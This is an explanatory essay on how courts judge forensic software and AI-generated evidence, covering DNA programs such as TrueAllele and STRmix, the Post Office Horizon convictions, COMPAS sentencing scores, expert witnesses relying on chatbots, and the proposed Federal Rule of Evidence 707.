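The three orders came in *Pickett* in New Jersey, *Ellis* in a federal court and *Watson* in Virginia. In *State v. Simmer* (2019), the Nebraska Supreme Court did not require independent testing of the code, even though it applied *Daubert*, which asks whether anyone can test a method. The table has only four *Daubert* cases, too few to rule out that defendants do better under one standard than the other. The timing may matter more, since all three orders are among the more recent rulings. In each, the defence could point to mistakes that reviewers had found in similar software.

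Many of the refusals had a weak basis. The first came from a Pennsylvania appeals court in *Commonwealth v. Foley* (2012), which accepted Perlin's view that validation studies are the best test of a program. The court cited two published studies without mentioning that Perlin had co-written both. Courts in California, Florida, New York, Ohio and Tennessee later relied on *Foley*, much as earlier courts had relied on *Marx* for bite marks. The New Jersey Appellate Division called the result a "house of cards".

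STRmix's early record in New York was not much stronger. In the 2016 hearing described in *People v Bullard-Daniel*, the prosecution's only witness was the director of the laboratory that wanted to use the program. Judge Catena cited that case a few months later when he found that STRmix was generally accepted.

New York's highest court has since ruled for TrueAllele in *The People v. John Wakefield*. DiFiore (2022) wrote that the trial judge had not abused his discretion in finding the program's approach generally accepted. That standard of review is lenient, so the ruling is a weaker endorsement than it may sound.

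### Corey Pickett's request

In April 2017 two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire handguns into a group of people. One person died, and a bullet hit a ten-year-old girl sitting in a car. The officers chased and arrested Corey Pickett and Jonathan Ferrara, and police found a revolver and a ski mask along the route Pickett had taken. Ordinary DNA analysis linked Pickett to the mask, but the samples from the revolver were too poor for this method, so the prosecution sent the data to Cybergenetics. The company's program, TrueAllele, linked Pickett to the revolver but did not link Ferrara to anything.

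No New Jersey court had ruled on TrueAllele before, so the trial judge held a *Frye* hearing. Perlin testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the program's source code and the records of how Cybergenetics had developed, tested and corrected it.

Perlin said that at least ten other groups had similar software and that competitors could profit from the code. The company offered to let a defence expert inspect the code under supervision and take notes by hand, but he would automatically owe $1 million if he mishandled the material, even by accident. Perlin also estimated that a person reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to read the program's 170,000 lines. He meant this to show that the code would be of little use, but it also meant that an inspection on the company's terms would achieve almost nothing.

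The trial judge refused the defence's request in June 2020, and the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed him the following February. It held that when the prosecution relies on novel software of this kind, a defendant who shows a particular need for the code may have it under a protective order, which forbids the defence to pass it on. To decide whether the defendant has shown such a need, a judge considers four things:

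- whether there is a rational basis for the request, including support from an expert;
- how specific the request is;
- how the court can protect the company's intellectual property;
- anything else that is particular to the case.

Pickett met the test, largely because his expert, the systems engineer Nathaniel Adams, explained in detail what he needed and why. Companies routinely hand over source code under protective orders in patent lawsuits, and the judges saw no reason to give a defendant charged with murder less access.

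The court also broadened *general acceptance* by including computer scientists in the relevant community, because TrueAllele combines genetics and statistics with software engineering. DNA analysts might accept the mathematics, but they could not vouch that the program's 170,000 lines of code carried it out correctly.

### What the errors in other programs showed

The best example from the courts is the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which New York City's medical examiner developed. According to Abebe and colleagues, it featured in more than 1,300 cases between 2011 and 2017. After a federal judge ordered the city to hand over the code, Adams found an undisclosed function that, in some circumstances, left a locus out of the calculation without notifying the user.

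Dropping a locus can hurt the suspect, because some loci count in the suspect's favour. If a program drops a locus with a ratio of 0.4, the overall ratio becomes two and a half times as high. Experts who filed a brief in *Pickett* said FST's function for dropping loci tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt. The published descriptions of FST did not mention the function, and the city may have added it after a validation study. The medical examiner's office stopped using the program.

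Courts approved FST before any outsider had seen its code. In *People v Lopez* (2015), a Bronx County Supreme Court judge rejected a challenge to FST, noting earlier rulings on the same question. In 2020, New York's highest court said that judges had been wrong to treat repeated rulings on FST as proof that it was reliable.

The evidence about STRmix is less convincing. Early in its opinion, the New Jersey Appellate Division suggested that analysts found mistakes in STRmix after a court forced its makers to reveal the code, but it later acknowledged that testing had revealed the errors first. One of the mistakes affected 60 criminal cases in Australia, though according to a newspaper report the court cited, the original and corrected ratios appeared to be the same. A STRmix (2021) statement, published within two weeks, said that some claims in the *Pickett* briefs were wrong. In a later case,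 *State v. Caneiro*, the State of New Jersey accused one of the experts behind those briefs of misciting a newspaper article, and complained that most of the defence experts had never tried STRmix. Prosecutors have an interest in making these complaints, but the one about not trying the program is fair.

### Is testing enough?

The developers argue, as PCAST did for human examiners, that courts should judge a method by testing its answers. Perlin told the court in *Pickett* that more than thirty validation studies and publications supported TrueAllele. American guidelines for validating such programs call for testing but do not require code review. Cybergenetics lets people try the software online without buying it. According to Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, the company has also let defence experts review the code in earlier cases.

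This is a good argument. A program also has some advantages over a human analyst, who may see the suspect's profile too early and then be biased toward finding it in the mixture.

Critics reply that the testing has not been independent. The New Jersey Appellate Division counted 36 validation studies of TrueAllele, of which seven were in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin was an author of six and was thanked for his guidance in the seventh. Most of the others came from Cybergenetics or from police laboratories, which had an interest in continuing to use the program. According to one brief, every study cited in the case predated the version of TrueAllele used on Pickett's samples.

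A second objection is that software can fail abruptly. A bridge that holds ten tonnes will almost certainly hold nine, but a program that handles nine mixtures correctly may fail on a tenth because it contains an instruction that applies only there. FST's hidden function worked this way. No set of studies can cover every combination of the factors that affect how well these programs perform. Abebe and colleagues cite research that lists more than twenty, such as the number of contributors, the amount of DNA and whether any contributors are related.

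The New Jersey judges added that a likelihood ratio has no true value to check it against. A laboratory can compare a breathalyser's reading with a blood test, but it cannot measure the correct ratio for a swab. The judges concluded that reading the code was the closest substitute. This goes too far, because tests can show whether the ratios are misleading overall. If the ratios are right, an unrelated person who did not contribute to the sample should receive a ratio of 1,000 or more at most once in 1,000 comparisons, and researchers can count how often this happens. However, juries do hear ratios as large as a billion, and confirming one this way would take about 3 billion comparisons in which no non-contributor reached that ratio.

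Reading the code can expose a hidden function or a programming mistake, but Abebe and colleagues point out that it reveals little about how often the program is wrong. They propose letting defence lawyers run the software on cases they choose. Hillary's lawyers, for example, could have run STRmix on mixtures containing a similarly tiny amount of one person's DNA and counted how often it implicated people who had not contributed.

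Such tests would probably help a court more than the code alone, and they threaten trade secrets less. Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often replace another, so a company that wants to protect its code could instead offer a working copy and enough computing power to run it. In *Pickett*, Adams asked on the defence's behalf to run the code as well as read it. FST suggests he was right to ask for both, because a tester who does not know a function exists may never try the samples that trigger it.

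All of this requires money and an expert, which many defendants do not have. A judge may also demand evidence that the program is faulty before granting access to it, but the defence needs access to find that evidence. Cen and colleagues call this a Catch-22. Pickett avoided it because somebody else had already gained access to FST.

### Who is the witness?

When an analyst tells a jury that a program produced a ratio of 4 billion, the lawyer can cross-examine the analyst, who may be honest and competent but not know why the number is so high. The American legal scholar Andrea Roth argued in 2017 that the law should treat some machine output as a kind of testimony. If a party offers the output to prove that what it conveys is true, the jury has to rely on the machine much as it relies on a witness.

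Courts distrust second-hand human statements because the person who made them may have lied, misspoken, misremembered or misperceived, and nobody can question that person in front of the jury. Roth pointed out that machines have comparable weaknesses. A designer can build a program to mislead, a programmer can make a mistake, the output can be ambiguous, and the assumptions behind the analysis can be wrong. A program that only stores a text message raises fewer of these concerns, because the jury is relying on the person who wrote the message rather than on the program.

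Roth proposed safeguards better suited to machines than an oath: standards for design and testing, access to the program before trial, and disclosure of its earlier outputs, so that the other side can point out inconsistencies in its results. In some cases, the people who built the program might also have to testify.

A New York appeals court came close to her view at an earlier stage of the *Wakefield* case. According to the New Jersey Appellate Division, the New York court decided in 2019 that TrueAllele's output was testimonial, meaning that the defendant had a constitutional right to confront its source. But the court regarded Perlin as that source, and he had been available for cross-examination. This was reasonable for a program whose main developer came to court. It would work less well for a program that hundreds of people had built, or that had learned its rules from data, because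 no single person could answer for the result.

Roth's argument depends on whether a jury has to trust a process it cannot see, as it does with a likelihood ratio. The argument holds even if one objects to calling a program's output testimony, on the grounds that a program has no beliefs and cannot lie.

### England and the Post Office

English law went in the opposite direction. From 1984, a party that relied on a computer record in a criminal trial had to show that the computer was working properly. Lawyers found the requirement burdensome, and Parliament repealed it in 1999 on the Law Commission's advice. Courts then returned to an older presumption that machines work correctly unless there is evidence that they didn't.

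At about the same time, the Post Office was introducing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. Independent sub-postmasters ran most local branches and had to cover any losses. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often accused the sub-postmaster of theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 sub-postmasters faced prosecution, and the Post Office itself brought about 700 of the cases.

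One of them was Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey. At her trial in 2010, the defence's computer expert could not get all the records he wanted. A Fujitsu engineer testified for the prosecution. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could make accounts show shortfalls that did not exist, and that its early version had not been remotely robust. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in 2024.

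The presumption was only one cause of this. The Post Office also failed to disclose what it knew about Horizon's faults, and some sub-postmasters pleaded guilty to avoid a worse charge. But the presumption made such failures much more dangerous, because a sub-postmaster had to produce some evidence that Horizon was unreliable, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence. American defendants face the same problem over source code, but English law also presumed that the computer was right.

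In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to change the presumption. Courts receive text messages, photographs and phone records every day, and calling an expert for each one would be wasteful. The ministry therefore suggested treating records that a device merely captures differently from evidence that software generates. Horizon shows that this distinction is hard to draw, since its users would have described it as a system for keeping records.

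### A secret score at sentencing

The programs in these cases helped to decide whether somebody had committed a crime. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court instead considered COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk that an offender will commit further crimes. The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis had seen a report with his COMPAS scores. The company behind COMPAS kept its method secret. Loomis argued that this violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information, because he could not check how the program had arrived at his scores.

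The court ruled against him. According to Cen and colleagues, it held that he could see the scores and check the information used to produce them, which came from his criminal record and his questionnaire answers. Earlier validation studies had also found the tool reasonably accurate.

Checking the inputs would have revealed a mistake in the defendant's record, but not whether the program gave some item too much weight. Validation studies of COMPAS existed, but none had tested it on people in Wisconsin. A prediction is also harder to refute than a DNA match, because if a judge imprisons a man because of a high score, nobody will find out whether he would have committed another crime had he stayed free.

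The court recognised some of these problems and required future reports containing COMPAS scores to carry a warning that the method is secret, that the scores rest on data about groups, and that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. A judge who reads the warning learns that the score may be unreliable for the defendant, but gets no help in working out how unreliable it is.

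## How do courts treat conclusions produced by AI?

Developers built TrueAllele and COMPAS for one task each, and researchers had at least tested each program on its task. Expert witnesses now also use general-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. These systems can answer almost any question, but for most questions nobody has measured their error rate. If the expert appears in court, the judge can apply Rule 702 or the Frye test as usual. The right procedure is less clear when a party offers an AI system's conclusion without an expert.

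### Experts who relied on AI

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a dispute over a trust in Saratoga County, New York, the expert for the party challenging how the trust had been run used Copilot to check his calculation of damages. According to a Law360 article reprinted in the meeting papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts the federal rules, he could not remember what he had typed, name the sources Copilot had used or explain how it worked. The court tried Copilot itself and got a different figure each time it entered the same query. It also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for use in court, and the response was to have experts verify them. The court found no evidence that Copilot was reliable, either in general or in this case, and did not trust the expert's figures.

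Repeating the query was a good test for a judge without technical training. If a program gives several answers to the same question about an amount of money, at most one of them is right. The test does not show how large the errors are, but the court did not need to know, because the party offering the expert had to show that his method was reliable. The test would also miss a program that gives the same wrong answer every time, which is how ordinary software usually fails. Copilot's statements about its own reliability deserve much less weight. If the program gives the same warning whether its calculations are right or wrong, the warning is not evidence either way.

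In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, which the same article describes, a federal court in Delaware excluded a damages expert who had used two commercial tools to value eight patents. He could not explain how the first tool calculated its score for a patent's impact. He understood how the second one worked, but he had given all its inputs equal weight without a reason. The court also doubted that some of those inputs, such as the number of inventors named on a patent, had much bearing on the patent's value. An expert can therefore understand how a tool works and still lack grounds for thinking that it measures the right thing.

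In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), an expert did not check what an AI gave him. Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation, submitted a written statement for Minnesota in a lawsuit over the state's law on AI-made fakes of political candidates. The statement, which he drafted with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o, cited two academic articles that do not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. Anyone could have found these errors by looking up the articles. The federal judge excluded the statement and would not let the state file a corrected version. Hancock stood by his opinions, and they may well have been sound. But a court that relies on an expert because it cannot evaluate his subject has good reason to care whether he checked what he could.

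### An expert's prompts

The expert in *Weber* had no record of what he had asked the AI, but an engineer in a Texas lawsuit had kept one, and it did him more harm. 3M had hired the engineer, Josh Autenrieth, as an expert after victims of a 2020 explosion at Watson Grinding, a Houston factory, sued the company. *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026), an article by the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck, reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers received 14,000 pages of documents the day before they were due to question him. A quick scan with Claude, another AI system, found five pages that looked like ChatGPT output. During the questioning, Autenrieth handed over about 350 pages of his ChatGPT history.

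One prompt to ChatGPT was a request to show how 3M was "0% at fault". The plaintiffs' lawyers called the expert as a witness and told the jury that AI had written 90% of his report. (CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* gives their claim as more than 80%.) The jury awarded $61.5 million and assigned 3M 30% of the fault. The verdict does not show how much the prompts mattered, because the jury also had other evidence about the explosion.

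That prompt is a problem because it asked for a particular conclusion. If ChatGPT would have defended 3M whatever had happened at the factory, its defence is no evidence that 3M was blameless. A similar worry arose in the *Hillary* case, where the prosecutor emailed the STRmix analyst to say what result to expect. Experts have always been able to start from the answer their client wants, but they seldom left such a clear written record of doing so.

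In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, a federal magistrate judge in Connecticut ordered an expert to hand over her prompts, which the Texas court had not ordered Autenrieth to do. The environmental group's expert, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes, had used a program based on ChatGPT to narrow the defendants' documents to a set she could work with. The judge held that the other side may examine an expert's method, and that choosing the documents was part of hers. The group objected, and the order was still on hold in early December 2026 while a district judge reviewed it.

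The magistrate judge's reasoning is persuasive, because the program may have discarded documents that count against Oreskes's opinion, and Oreskes would never have seen them. But nobody can tell from the prompts alone what the program missed; somebody has to read a random sample of the rejected documents. If a sample of 300 contains nothing relevant, probably less than about 1% of all the rejected documents are relevant, by the same 3/*n* rule that applies to error rates. Out of 100,000 rejected documents, that could still be about 1,000 relevant ones.

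Lawyers can ask about prompts only if they suspect that an expert used AI. In *Taction Technology v. Apple*, Apple argued that an expert must have used AI because her corrected report contained more em dashes, and the court was unimpressed. Watermarks may provide better evidence. Google already puts a statistical watermark in text from its Gemini app, and Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would do something similar. A watermark can indicate how likely it is that a particular model wrote a passage, but not whether the passage is true.

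### Output with no expert behind it

Lawyers could question all these experts about the AI they had used. In an abstract quoted in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, gives the example of a police officer who describes a crime to ChatGPT and then testifies that ChatGPT named the defendant as the culprit. Bellin says that no American evidence rule squarely prevents such testimony. Rule 702 covers expert opinions, but the officer offers no opinion of his own and only reports what appeared on the screen.

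The party offering the output usually has to show just that it is relevant and authentic, according to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026). Authentic here means that ChatGPT really did produce the text. For some computer output, a written certificate is enough. But a genuine printout can contain a false conclusion. (Deepfakes raise the question of authenticity, which is a different one.)

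This creates a bad incentive, because a party whose expert would struggle to defend its AI system under Rule 702 may do better to offer the system's output without an expert.

### The progress of proposed Rule 707

The federal rulemakers tried to close this gap with a new Rule 707. In May 2025 the advisory committee voted 8 to 1 to publish a draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, as National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports. The draft, published in August, covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert but that would count as expert testimony if a witness gave it. Such evidence would have to meet Rule 702's reliability requirements. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments such as thermometers and scales.

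The committee held public hearings on 15 and 29 January 2026 and had received 59 written comments when the deadline passed in February. Only three supported the draft as it stood. Another 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it, according to the minutes attached to Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. (Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, chairs the committee.)

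Commenters disagreed most about whether AI output should ever come in without an expert to vouch for it. For the May 2026 meeting, Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, drafted three versions that answered this differently:

| Version | Must an expert satisfy the judge that the AI is reliable? | Must an expert also testify at the trial? |
|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | No |
| Two | Ordinarily | No |
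| Three | Yes | Yes |

The members preferred the second version. They had changed the draft so much that they would have had to publish it for comment again, and they decided to consult technical experts and trial lawyers first.

Those experts met the committee in Boston on 15 October and struggled to distinguish AI from ordinary software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By 3 November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, Overley (2026) reported in Law360. Even if they revive it, the rule is years away, since Bloomberg Law had already calculated in May that it could not take effect for more than three years (*Proposed FRE 707 Stalls*, 2026).

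### What the redraft would require

In the May redraft, federal rulemakers tried to say when a court should accept a conclusion that nobody can explain. The redraft replaces "machine-generated evidence" with "artificial intelligence" and writes out Rule 702's reliability requirements in full instead of referring to that rule. It also requires the party offering AI output to give the other side reasonable notice.

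To meet these requirements, that party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional circumstances the judge could accept other proof. The committee's note gives the example of convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate. In November 2025 the committee's draft note said that meeting the standards without an expert would be difficult and sometimes impossible, but by May the committee had strengthened this to "ordinarily be impossible".

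The note also lists questions for the judge:

- Do the training data represent the population involved in the case?
- Has anyone validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances?
- What records does the system keep, and can somebody reproduce or audit the output?
- Have people independent of the developer evaluated it, and can they and the opposing party get access to it?
- Does the opposing party know as much about how it works as it would learn about a human expert's reasoning?

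A judge who had worked through the disputes over fingerprints and DNA software would recognise most of this list. Asking about access would have helped Corey Pickett, who had to go to an appeals court to get TrueAllele's code. Asking about records would have settled *Weber* quickly.

#### When nobody can explain the result

If nobody can explain how an AI system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party offering the result has not shown the method to be reliable. But the party can overcome this by presenting an expert who describes how the developers trained the system and by showing, for example through validation studies, that the system has a low error rate.

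The committee wrote that an AI process can "sometimes" become inexplicable because the machine has developed the ability to program itself. The word "sometimes" is misleading, because neural networks, including chatbots and modern face-matching programs, normally produce results that nobody can explain. If judges followed the note, a large share of AI conclusions would therefore start out inadmissible, and validation would be the main way to get them admitted.

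It is also unclear how the two exceptions fit together. Strong validation can excuse a party from providing an expert, and validation together with an expert can excuse it from explaining the result. The rule's text seems to let a party omit both the expert and the explanation in an exceptional case, but the note is written as if an expert will be there to describe the training. On either reading, a party needs validation if nobody can explain its system.

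Suppose a shop's camera records a robbery, an officer runs the image through a face-matching program, and the program returns the defendant as a match. The officer knows only how to upload a picture. Under the redraft, the prosecutor would ordinarily have to provide an expert. Andrea Roth, who advised the committee, read this as allowing a written statement rather than testimony in person. The expert could not explain why the program scored the two faces as alike, but could describe the photographs the developers trained it on and the tests it had passed.

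If those tests used well-lit passport photographs and the camera's image was dark and grainy, the evidence should fail, no matter how low the measured error rate was. She would also have to deal with the risk that the database search had picked out a lookalike, as it did in the Mayfield case.

The second version requires an expert only to satisfy the judge, so if the judge admitted the match, the jury might hear it without an expert present. The defence could offer its own expert, or show that the program had given inconsistent results, but it could not cross-examine the program. The committee considered this a real concern and suggested that judges warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. The November draft had also warned them not to assume that it was unreliable, but the May redraft dropped those words. Such a warning has the same weakness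 as the one on COMPAS scores. Jurors would do better to hear the error rate from someone who can answer questions about it.

### Objections to the rule

The Justice Department would rather have no Rule 707. It told the committee that parties are not yet offering AI evidence without experts, so the problem remains hypothetical. Federal public defenders disagreed. Nicole Owens, a defender from Idaho, said such evidence was already coming into their cases. She was concerned about AI tools that analyse the contents of a phone, for instance to infer relationships between people, which an expert would normally do. She did not object to software that only copies the contents.

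The committee's papers also describe a lawsuit over a facial recognition match that police had obtained from a database made up largely of people of colour with traffic tickets. Nobody had trained the officers to use the software. The court let a claim against the police department go ahead. The case shows how police may obtain such matches, but not that juries hear them. However, defence lawyers often do not object, and a count of court rulings would miss those cases, so waiting for more rulings may make the problem look smaller than it is.

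The Justice Department also thought Rule 707 redundant, because judges can already demand an expert under Rule 611, which lets them control how parties present evidence. Capra thought *Weber* and *Nuvasive* supported the new rule. In both cases the courts had insisted on evidence that the AI was reliable when an expert relied on it, so it seemed obvious to him that a party should have to supply the same evidence when there is no expert. He is right about what the law should require, but the two cases do not show what judges do when there is no expert to question. Roth pointed out that a judge can currently admit an AI tool's analysis through an ordinary witness without any reliability review. Rule 707 would require the judge to step in, rather than leaving that to her discretion under Rule 611.

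Many commenters called the published draft overbroad. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, warned that it could catch location data and surveillance footage that courts admit every day. The redraft changes "machine-generated" to "artificial intelligence", but this narrows the rule only a little. Its definition comes from a 2020 statute and covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, which arguably includes a satnav. The committee added an exception for facts that nobody reasonably disputes, such as distances on Google Maps, but the Justice Department considered the exception too subjective.

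The fear that the rule would cover too much seems exaggerated, though, because both drafts apply only to output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. A video of a car park is not an opinion, so it should stay outside the rule however broad the definition of "intelligence" is. The definition matters more in borderline cases, such as when software sharpens a blurred number plate by guessing the missing detail.

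Cost is a more serious objection. A party would need an expert who understands the system, and the company that sells it may refuse to disclose its training data or error rates. Critics expect this to favour wealthy litigants. The cost would hurt a poor defendant who wanted to use AI output in his own favour. But when the prosecution offers the output, the prosecution has to pay for the expert. A defendant who cannot afford an expert is then better off than he is today, when he may have to rebut the output without help.

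Some opponents of the published draft wanted a stricter rule. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) supported the draft's aims but argued that its text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Others feared that lawyers would learn from the draft how to get AI output admitted without an expert. The committee answered this last criticism best, by writing an expert requirement into the redraft.

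Testimony that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) published for its first hearing opposed any use of the terms of human expertise and urged the committee to write standards for machines. Capra replied that a court would then judge the same AI system by one standard if an expert relied on it and by another if no expert did. The American College of Trial Lawyers, which endorsed the rule in February 2026, likewise argued that AI output often works like expert testimony and should meet the same standard. The note's list of questions partly satisfies both sides, since it keeps the general requirements and explains what they mean for software.

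### Treating the output as hearsay

Bellin agrees that there is a gap, but in *Evidence Law's AI Problem and the Hearsay Solution* he looks to the much older hearsay rule to fill it. Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers as evidence that the statement is true. Courts exclude it unless an exception applies. If a stranger in the street had told the officer that the defendant did it, the officer could not normally repeat this to the jury as proof. If courts treated ChatGPT's answer the same way, he could not normally repeat that either.

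Under such a rule, the judge would not have to work out how reliable ChatGPT is. That would help, because few of the judges in Gatowski's survey could explain an error rate. Experts could still use AI, because the federal rules let them rely on hearsay if others in their field reasonably would, and the judge would then examine the AI under Rule 702. But the rule would also shut out good evidence. Even a thoroughly validated system would need an expert or an exception to the hearsay rule, whereas the May redraft leaves judges some room to accept strong validation by itself.

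The federal rules define hearsay as a statement by a person, so courts or rulemakers would have to stretch or change the definition to cover AI output. The advisory committee thought the hearsay rule a poor fit for another reason. The remedy for hearsay is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. But nobody can cross-examine a dead witness either, and courts normally treat that as a reason to be wary of secondhand accounts of what the witness said. The committee's point shows that cross-examination cannot solve the problem, but it does not justify admitting the statement.

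Bellin's approach would still require courts to separate conclusions from mere readings, such as a thermometer's, which nobody wants to exclude just because the instrument cannot testify.

### Ontario's proposal

Ontario has gone further than the American committee in one respect, because its proposed rules for civil cases also cover AI that an expert uses in a report. In 2025 a subcommittee of the province's Civil Rules Committee consulted lawyers on the proposed rules, which would also define AI, set requirements for parties who offer AI-generated evidence, and create a procedure for challenging its authenticity. A member of that subcommittee explains in Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) that parties would have to disclose the system they used, how it was trained and what prompts they entered. Judges would keep their discretion to assess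 reliability.

The Toronto Lawyers' Association objected, as the Justice Department had, that existing law can already deal with such evidence. The committee still sent its proposal to Ontario's attorney general. Early in November, Wilbur (2026) reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that the text of the rules would appear that month. On 18 November, lawyers were still waiting for it.

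A duty like this would have left the parties in the Shell case little to argue about, because Oreskes's side would have had to hand over her prompts from the start. The duty to disclose training is harder to meet. A litigant who used a commercial chatbot can print out the conversation, but usually only the company that built the chatbot knows in any detail how it was trained.

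## Must a professional be able to explain the conclusion, or only the reasons for trusting it?

Under disclosure rules like Ontario's, a court would learn what somebody asked an AI system and how its developers had trained it. It would not learn why the system gave that particular answer, which nobody can explain for most modern systems.

Suppose a radiologist tells a patient that he probably has lung cancer, and he asks how she knows. She might give a reason for the conclusion by pointing to a spot with ragged edges on the scan and explaining why such spots worry doctors. Or she might give a reason for relying on her AI system, saying that she cannot see what it detected but that it found 94 of 100 such cancers in an independent test at similar hospitals and rarely raised a false alarm. She is answerable for the diagnosis, which means she owes the patient reasons when he asks for them. Philosophers,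 lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether reasons for relying on the system are enough.

### What judges explain

Judges who admit an expert usually explain only why the jury may rely on him. In *Wakefield*, New York's highest court approved TrueAllele based on evidence of its reliability and scientists' acceptance of the method, without working out why the program had produced its likelihood ratio. *The Right to a Glass Box* (Garrett and Rudin, 2024) quotes the court conceding that the software was proprietary and that its developer had taken part in many of the validation studies. In *Joiner*, unusually, the judge examined the studies behind the experts' conclusion.

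A judge can accept an expert's conclusion without giving the reasons for it partly because the expert can explain them when lawyers question him in court. Nobody can explain how an opaque system reached its conclusion, so the judge needs much better reasons for relying on it.

*From understanding to justifying* (Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues, 2024) uses a weather forecast to distinguish having a good reason to believe a conclusion from being able to explain it. Someone who takes an umbrella because the national weather service predicts rain has a good reason to believe the forecast. Explaining it would mean showing how the service turned its measurements into a probability, which few people who rely on the forecast could do. Durán and his colleagues call having a good reason to believe a conclusion *justification*, and think it is all that most users of forensic AI need.

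*Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* points out that people who act on a computer's results cannot simply assume the results are correct, since a mistake may have serious moral and legal consequences. Brewer and Ward made similar demands of jurors who rely on human experts.

### Medicine without explanations

The philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine should often settle for tested accuracy without an explanation, because doctors have rarely had much more. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium steadies people's moods. Plausible theories have also done a lot of harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that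 this explanation was false.

London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. Engineers understand loads and materials so well that their explanation of why a bridge will stand is also strong evidence that it will. Medical theories are much less complete, so he would trust a careful trial over an explanation. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". If an opaque system finds 95 of every 100 cancers and a simpler one that doctors can follow finds 90, a hospital that chooses the simpler one will miss 50 more cancers among 1,000 patients who have the disease.

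*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that doctors may prefer a system they can follow even if it is less accurate, and that this gives designers a reason to value interpretability. This makes some practical sense, because an accurate system saves nobody if doctors ignore its advice. But doctors could also learn to trust a system that has tested well, so their present preference is a weak reason to accept a less accurate system and more deaths.

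A pneumonia example is harder for London to answer. Researchers found that a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The hospital's records did show this pattern, because doctors sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A doctor who used the ratings to decide who could safely go home might have discharged the patients in most danger. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that let them see and change the weight given to asthma.

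London answers that the network correctly predicted who dies under standard treatment, which was the question its data could answer, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different question. He is correct, but somebody has to notice that the questions differ. The network would have done well in a test on more records from the same hospital. A trial in which doctors acted on its ratings might have exposed the problem, but patients might have died as a result. Someone who could read the model might have spotted the problem beforehand, if she knew enough medicine to find the result odd.

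### What makes a system reliable?

Durán calls his theory computational reliabilism. It holds that people are justified in believing a system's output if they have good grounds for thinking the system is reliable, even if it occasionally makes mistakes. He and the ethicist Karin Jongsma had earlier defended this view of medical AI. They added that a trustworthy result does not by itself tell a doctor what to do, so she still has to deliberate.

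Durán (2025) applies the theory to researchers who used an AI system from the company BenevolentAI and proposed baricitinib, an existing drug, as a treatment. He asks what entitled them to believe the result without knowing how the algorithm worked. This case is fairly easy because researchers can test the drug in a trial. When a program compares two voices for a court, there is usually no such test afterwards.

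Durán and his co-authors on the forensic paper, who include researchers from the Netherlands Forensic Institute, think that accuracy alone is not enough. They discuss a 2016 study by Wu and Zhang, who claimed that their program could tell criminals from other people by their faces, with an accuracy of about 90%. Durán and his colleagues reject the claim after looking at three types of evidence, which they call reliability indicators:

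| Type of indicator | What it includes | How the face program did |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Measured error rates, test data that resemble the case, repeated runs on different samples, tests on unusual inputs, careful software development | High accuracy, but the photographs of criminals came from the authorities and the others from the web |
| Scientific | Knowledge that makes it plausible to get this output from this input | None, since the idea belongs to discredited theories such as phrenology |
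| Social | Peer review, debate among specialists, standards, certification, general acceptance | No peer review and no general acceptance |

If the police pictures had different lighting or expressions from those on the web, the program could have succeeded by sorting the pictures by source, without learning anything about criminals. Convictions are also a poor record of who has committed a crime.

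Durán and his colleagues think that programs for comparing faces do much better. Everyone knows that people can recognise each other by their faces, and experts can test how well a program does so in conditions like those of the case. Nobody can fully explain the similarity score that the program gives two images, but an expert can collect other pairs with similar lighting and resolution, and count how often pairs of the same person and pairs of different people get that score.

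Suppose the score is 80 and, to use invented figures, 20% of same-person pairs score about 80, compared with 0.1% of different-person pairs. That score is then 200 times as likely if the two images show the same person as if they show different people. If the images are dark, and the figures for such images are 10% and 2%, the score is only five times as likely. The expert can explain every part of this calculation except the score. A lawyer can ask her why she chose those comparison images, because a bad choice makes the ratio wrong however good the program is.

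#### Which indicators should count most?

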